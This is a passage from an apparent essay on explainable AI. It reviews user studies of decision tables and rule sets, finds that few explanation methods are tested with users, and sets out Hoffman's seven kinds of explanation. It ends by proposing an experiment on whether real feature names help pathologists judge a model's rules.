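Rules and tables have the clearest successes in experiments that test whether people can use explanations. Muggleton and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. In a 2011 study by Johan Huysmans and colleagues, people solved problems faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with trees or rules, and preferred the tables. In 2016 Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared a set of independent rules with a list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. People who read the set described the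 classes in their own words three times as accurately, and more briefly. This is probably because the reader of a list has to keep every earlier rule in mind.

Unlike in the clinical experiments, the rules here were the whole model, so they could not misdescribe it. The researchers also asked people about the model rather than about patients. Someone who perfectly understood a bad rule would get full marks, so the results do not show that tables or rule sets would have protected the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

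### How rarely anyone checks

Most explanation methods are never tested with users. In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues searched more than 18,000 papers on explainability and found that fewer than 1% tested their claims on people. They used keywords to find candidates, so they probably missed some, and many of the papers were not proposing a method. An earlier review by Meike Nauta and colleagues gives a fairer figure for new methods. It examined more than 300 papers from major conferences that each introduced a method, and found that only one in five evaluated it with users.

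Afroogh and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Hoffman of what existing systems offer their users. Hoffman started from 165 articles and kept 34 systems, published from 2019 to 2021, that actually generated explanations. The analysis sorts explanations into seven kinds:

1. basic surface features of the input;
2. examples of success;
3. examples of failure;
4. the system's reasoning;
5. a diagnosis of its failures;
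6. exploration by the user;
7. interactive adaptation, in which the system and the user respond to each other.

Later kinds do more to help users make sense of the system, and interactive adaptation does the most. Most of the 34 systems offered only the earlier kinds or did not interact with the user at all, and interactive adaptation was the rarest. A heatmap of a tissue sample would rank near the bottom of this scale, but it would rank higher if a doctor could change the bare-nuclei score and see how the output changed. Ranking a system this way doesn't involve testing its users, though, and the island game suggests that more explanation can leave people worse off.

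### Do domain terms make the difference?

Nobody seems to have directly tested the 2020 survey's central claim, that explanations in domain terms succeed where quasi-explanations fail. The clinical experiments mostly compare an explanation with no explanation, or one technical method with another. Their results suggest that heatmaps and importance scores help doctors little, which is consistent with the claim. But without a group of doctors who received the same information in medical terms, we can't tell whether the vocabulary was the reason.

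The family-tree test comes closest. Students who saw "mother" and "father" scored higher on all four relations than those who saw codes, but the difference was statistically significant for only one relation. In the pilot study, 13 of 16 computer-science students with strong training in logic answered every question correctly, whichever version they saw. Familiar words therefore seem to help people who find the logic difficult. However, the students were not experts judging a model in their own field, and the codes were not typical quasi-explanations, since each code stood for an ordinary concept rather than a weight or a distance.

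There is even less evidence for the survey's own remedies. People found patterns more easily in paired star displays than in ordinary ones, but this shows only that one lossless display is easier to read than another. There seems to be no trial showing that doctors diagnose better with General Line Coordinates, or with fuzzy rules, than with a plain list of the patient's values.

A simple experiment could test whether real feature names help people judge a model's rules. Researchers could show half of a group of pathologists a few rules with the real names, such as "clump thickness above 8.5", and the other half the same rules with symbols such as "x₁" in place of the names. Both groups would see all nine scores for every patient, and some of the rules would be wrong. A pathologist who reads "malignant because mitoses are below 2" can object at once that few cell divisions are a good sign,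 but nobody can object to "x₉ is below 2". Real names could also do harm, because a wrong rule about abnormal chromatin sounds right to anyone who knows the disease. Researchers would therefore have to count both how often each group accepted wrong rules and how often it rejected correct ones.
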